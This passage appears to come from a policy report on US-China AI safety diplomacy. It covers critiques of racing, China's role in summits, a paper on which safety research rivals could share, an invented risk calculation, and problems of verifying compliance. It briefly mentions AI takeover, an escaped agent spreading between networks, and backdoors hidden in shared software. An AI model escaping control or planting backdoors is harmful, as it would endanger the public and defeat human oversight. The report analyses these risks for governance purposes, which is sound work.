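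Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, had already answered the 2024 version in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so in his view whoever won the race to build one would not be able to control it.

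Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks what a lead would consist of, how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that Washington would still control it. Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, objected to the moral picture of good democracies that must stop bad autocracies.

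These replies weaken the claim that a lead would make the United States safe. Amodei also argues that a Chinese lead would be worse, and the replies do less to weaken that claim. Anthropic's commercial interest in limits on its Chinese competitors is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

It is also unclear whether the United States can widen its lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks, according to VOA. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, China Daily reported. Such percentages can mislead, because leading models often score close to the maximum even when they are months apart in ability. But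 if the gap is not widening, a policy of negotiating only after it does could postpone agreement indefinitely.

### Legitimacy, leaks and promises

Liz Truss wanted Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to Bletchley Park, and Lauren Lovelace spoke for the United States against the UN panel. Both objected to giving influence to governments that use AI to control their people. China does use these meetings for publicity, but it has gained most where the Americans rejected the text, as in Paris.

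An invitation also adds only limited respectability, since China already has a veto in the Security Council and did not need a Western host's approval to find 37 other signatories for WAICO.

Nobody has published evidence that China obtained a secret through an AI summit. China was left out of the sessions most likely to reveal one, such as the testing discussions at Bletchley Park and the exercises of the AI safety institutes. Washington mostly complains about how Chinese companies use American products. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry called the claims groundless and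 said that many AI companies use distillation.

Leaving China out of a summit would not stop distillation. AI companies can do more to prevent it by controlling who uses their models. According to Chhabra, Anthropic has since September 2025 refused service to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. The risk of leaks is a serious reason not to share tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, but a weak reason to keep China out of a summit.

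The cases give more support to the complaint that nobody can check Beijing's promises. The Bletchley Declaration, the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding all lacked a published way to check compliance. But American promises are no firmer, as Washington's reversal on military AI showed. Distrust is therefore a reason to write promises that outsiders can check, whichever country makes them.

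### Why supporters want both leaders included

Rishi Sunak told his critics in 2023 that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power, and every host of the summit series since has invited China. The scientists who agree with him mainly worry about accidents and loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton told the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 that he expected rival governments to cooperate on preventing AI from taking over, because no government wants that, but not on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, where their interests conflict. He compared the shared interest in preventing a takeover to the American and Soviet interest in avoiding nuclear war. For the same reason, Yoshua Bengio has signed statements with Chinese scientists calling for red lines.

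Hinton's distinction explains some of what has happened. The presidents found it easiest to agree on human control of nuclear weapons and on warnings about accidents. The breach of the Australian health portal shows that borders offer little protection. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so if a safety rule bound only American companies, people everywhere could still download a capable model that hadn't been tested under it.

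However, including China has not usually produced strong rules. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration because it required very little, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which include Russia, have not yet produced agreed limits.

A rival can also adopt a safety practice without joining the forum that produced it, as Chinese companies did with their domestic version of the Seoul commitments. Tegmark has argued that the United States and China could each impose safety standards out of self-interest, since neither wants to lose control of its own systems. If he is right, exclusion does less harm than supporters of engagement suggest, but each country would still have to believe that the other's standards are real.

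### Beijing's complaints

Beijing says it wants to cooperate on AI but objects to the terms. Its complaint about "exclusive groups" has some basis because China is not in the network of AI safety institutes, though it is not known to have asked to join.

On chips, China's minister of state security wrote in September 2026 that some countries were using talk of national security to keep others from advanced technology, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing the Washington Post. The Insider presented his article as a response to Amodei's essay, but the two came out the same weekend, so he had probably written his before the essay appeared. He also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, ABC News reported.

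Chinese officials and state media responded with hostility to Amodei's call to slow down. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to contain China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but the Associated Press attributed it to the newspaper, which is more likely. Chinese government advisers rejected the call again in Hong Kong in December.

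China has an understandable reason to refuse, because if both countries slowed down together, the one behind would stay behind. Alberto, who took Amodei's worries seriously, thought the plan need not endanger Western dominance because China was too far back. Beijing also suspects that the plan would preserve that dominance. Trump was another obstacle. He had dismissed the idea the day before Guo spoke, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

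Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a policy institute in New York, asked what safety cooperation would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Many safety experiments need a lot of computing power, so the restrictions would be a practical difficulty as well as a grievance for China. Falcucci argued in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that it was unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He cited research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, and suggested talking about what both sides stand to lose.

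Beijing turned out to be less sensitive than he expected. Eleven days after Guo's remarks, the two governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel, and their contacts continued after the new chip rule in November. China will evidently talk while it protests. It is harder to say whether it would also accept a burdensome restriction while protesting, and no one has yet asked it to.

### Subjects that reveal little

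*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) partly answers Lee. It sorts safety research by how much a rival could gain from taking part. Bengio is one of its 22 authors.

Joint AI safety work with a rival has four possible dangers. It might make AI more powerful everywhere, since some safety techniques also improve performance. It might help the rival more than its partner. It might expose other national secrets, such as weak points in the networks that a cyber test is supposed to protect. And a dishonest partner might sabotage the work by hiding a backdoor, or secret means of access, in shared software.

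| Area of research | What makes sharing risky | What rivals could share more safely |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about an AI system | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware or security arrangements; a partner may build in a way to cheat | Tools that check only what both sides have agreed to disclose, developed in the open |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and good practice | Governments may steer the drafting to help their own firms | Written versions of established practice; a common definition of an AI incident |
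| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | A partner may use it to build more capable or harmful systems | General testing software, such as Britain's Inspect |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Tests of dangerous abilities may reveal secrets and methods for getting more out of a model | Tests for false or biased answers; research on making tests reliable |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the most suitable, but they do not advise against the other two. Verification suits rivals because it confirms or refutes an existing claim. A tool might check whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset without revealing anything else about the model. People can measure how much computing a training run used without learning how to build a better model. Both governments are more likely to trust a tool that their own engineers helped design.

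Protocols mostly record what all the participants already know, so they reveal little. James Andrew Lewis rejected arms control as a framework but considered standards, principles and guidelines more realistic, according to China Daily. The main risk is political. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have used the ITU to push standards that favour them, but call this "more the exception than the rule".

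Evaluations are harder to share because testers try to find the most a model can do, and their methods can also help developers. For example, telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and the instruction became useful to developers too.

The Cold War offers precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both sides benefited, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the others would see.

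The authors ranked the four areas by judgement, not measurement. They did not compare the areas' benefits, and cooperation on the subjects that reveal least may also do least to prevent a disaster. None of them lists a Chinese institution, so the ranking reflects one side's view of what rivals could share. Two work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists and has an interest in showing that such contacts are safe.

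### A worked example

The value of including a rival depends on how much its compliance reduces risk and how much its participation adds. The following invented numbers illustrate how the two interact.

Suppose two states, A and B, each run a 10% risk of a serious AI accident over some period, and a safety standard cuts a state's risk to 4%. If accidents in the two states are independent, the chance that both avoid one is the product of their separate chances of doing so, and the total risk is 1 minus that product.

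- If neither adopts the standard, the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19%.
- If only A adopts it, the total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.90, or 13.6%.
- If both adopt it, the total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.8%.

A can therefore do a good deal alone, but B's compliance raises the chance of avoiding an accident by almost six more percentage points, which is the argument for engagement. Now suppose that admitting B also adds some amount *x* to each state's accident risk, perhaps because shared knowledge speeds up AI development. Including B no longer helps once (0.96 − *x*)² falls to 0.864, the chance of avoiding an accident when A acts alone. This happens when *x* is about 0.03, so engagement is worthwhile only if it adds less than about three percentage points to each state's risk.

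B might also sign and not comply. If its participation added no risk, the total would return to 13.6%, the same as if A had never invited it. A would have wasted some diplomatic effort but would be no less safe. If its participation did add risk, A would be less safe than if it had acted alone, because the leak would remain even though B ignored the standard. The last column of the table shows how likely B must be to comply for the invitation to lower the expected risk.

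| Risk that engagement adds to each state | Total if B complies | Total if B cheats | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 13.6% | Any above zero |
| 1 point | 9.8% | 15.5% | 32% |
| 2 points | 11.6% | 17.3% | 65% |
| 3 points | 13.5% | 19.1% | 98% |

A can reasonably deal with a state it hardly trusts on a harmless subject, but on a sensitive one it needs to be nearly certain that the state is trustworthy. The table thus supports the approach of Bucknall and colleagues for governments that cannot inspect each other.

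Inspections can add risk. If engagement adds one percentage point to each state's risk and B has a 40% chance of complying, the expected total is 13.2%, slightly lower than if B were left out. If inspectors then had to see enough of each state's laboratories to add another point, they would have to raise the chance of compliance above about 73%, or the total would be higher than without inspections. Raising it to 90% would bring the total down to 12.2%.

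The example counts only accidents, whereas Amodei also fears what an authoritarian government would deliberately do with a lead in AI. It treats all accidents as equally bad and unconnected, although an escaped agent could spread from one state's networks to the other's, and both states might make the same mistake. It assumes that B would adopt the standard only if invited and that A always complies, but the American record does not guarantee compliance. It also ignores other countries, which face the same danger but have no vote.

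Above all, it assigns B a chance of cheating without explaining why B would cheat. According to The New Indian Express, a preprint by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute addresses that question by modeling a race between a leader and a laggard. The result depends on the gap between the two, how much the winner gains, how much both would lose if AI escaped control, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win.

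Four situations can follow. In the first, both sides prefer to pause whatever the other does. In the second, both race. In the third, both would like to pause but each fears that the other would take advantage, and reliable checks would help most here. In the fourth, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

The New Indian Express placed Amodei's essay in that last case, because he expects China to keep going and wants export controls to stop it from catching up. In the model, though, Subversion ends when the laggard grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. If so, showing Chinese officials what went wrong at Hugging Face might do more to end it than another export rule. A two-player model cannot establish that, since real chip controls may also limit how quickly a laggard can sprint.

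### Checking compliance

Governments have usually agreed to limit activities they could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they could not reliably detect. Amodei models his speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American-Soviet negotiations on nuclear missiles. As The New Indian Express pointed out, a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

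For American companies, Amodei wants to solve this with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with much the same access as its own risk staff. He compares them with bank supervisors. This approach would be much harder to extend to China. Neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators into its best laboratories, and if each used its own evaluators, the other would have to trust their reports. Amodei acknowledges that a full global pause would be very hard to verify.

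An agreement could start with promises that can be checked with less access. Outsiders might notice if a released model helped users make a biological weapon, because they could try it themselves, but they could not see what a government did with a private copy. They can check a promise to test models before release if the developer has to publish results and they can repeat some of the tests. Checking a limit on the total computing used in a training run would need instruments in chips or data centres. Bucknall and colleagues say methods for this are at an early stage and would have to resist physical tampering. They consider mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour inadequate for today's language models.

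The history of test bans suggests that what governments can check changes over time. In 1988, as part of the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this work helped advance arms control agreements. The two governments ran the experiment to find out whether the method worked, before they trusted each other or had a finished method.

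In a modest equivalent for AI, engineers from both countries would try to measure the computing used in a training run that neither side cares about, and then try to fool the measurement. That would fit the area that Bucknall and colleagues think is safest to share. Descriptions of the US-China dialogue published so far mention nothing like this.
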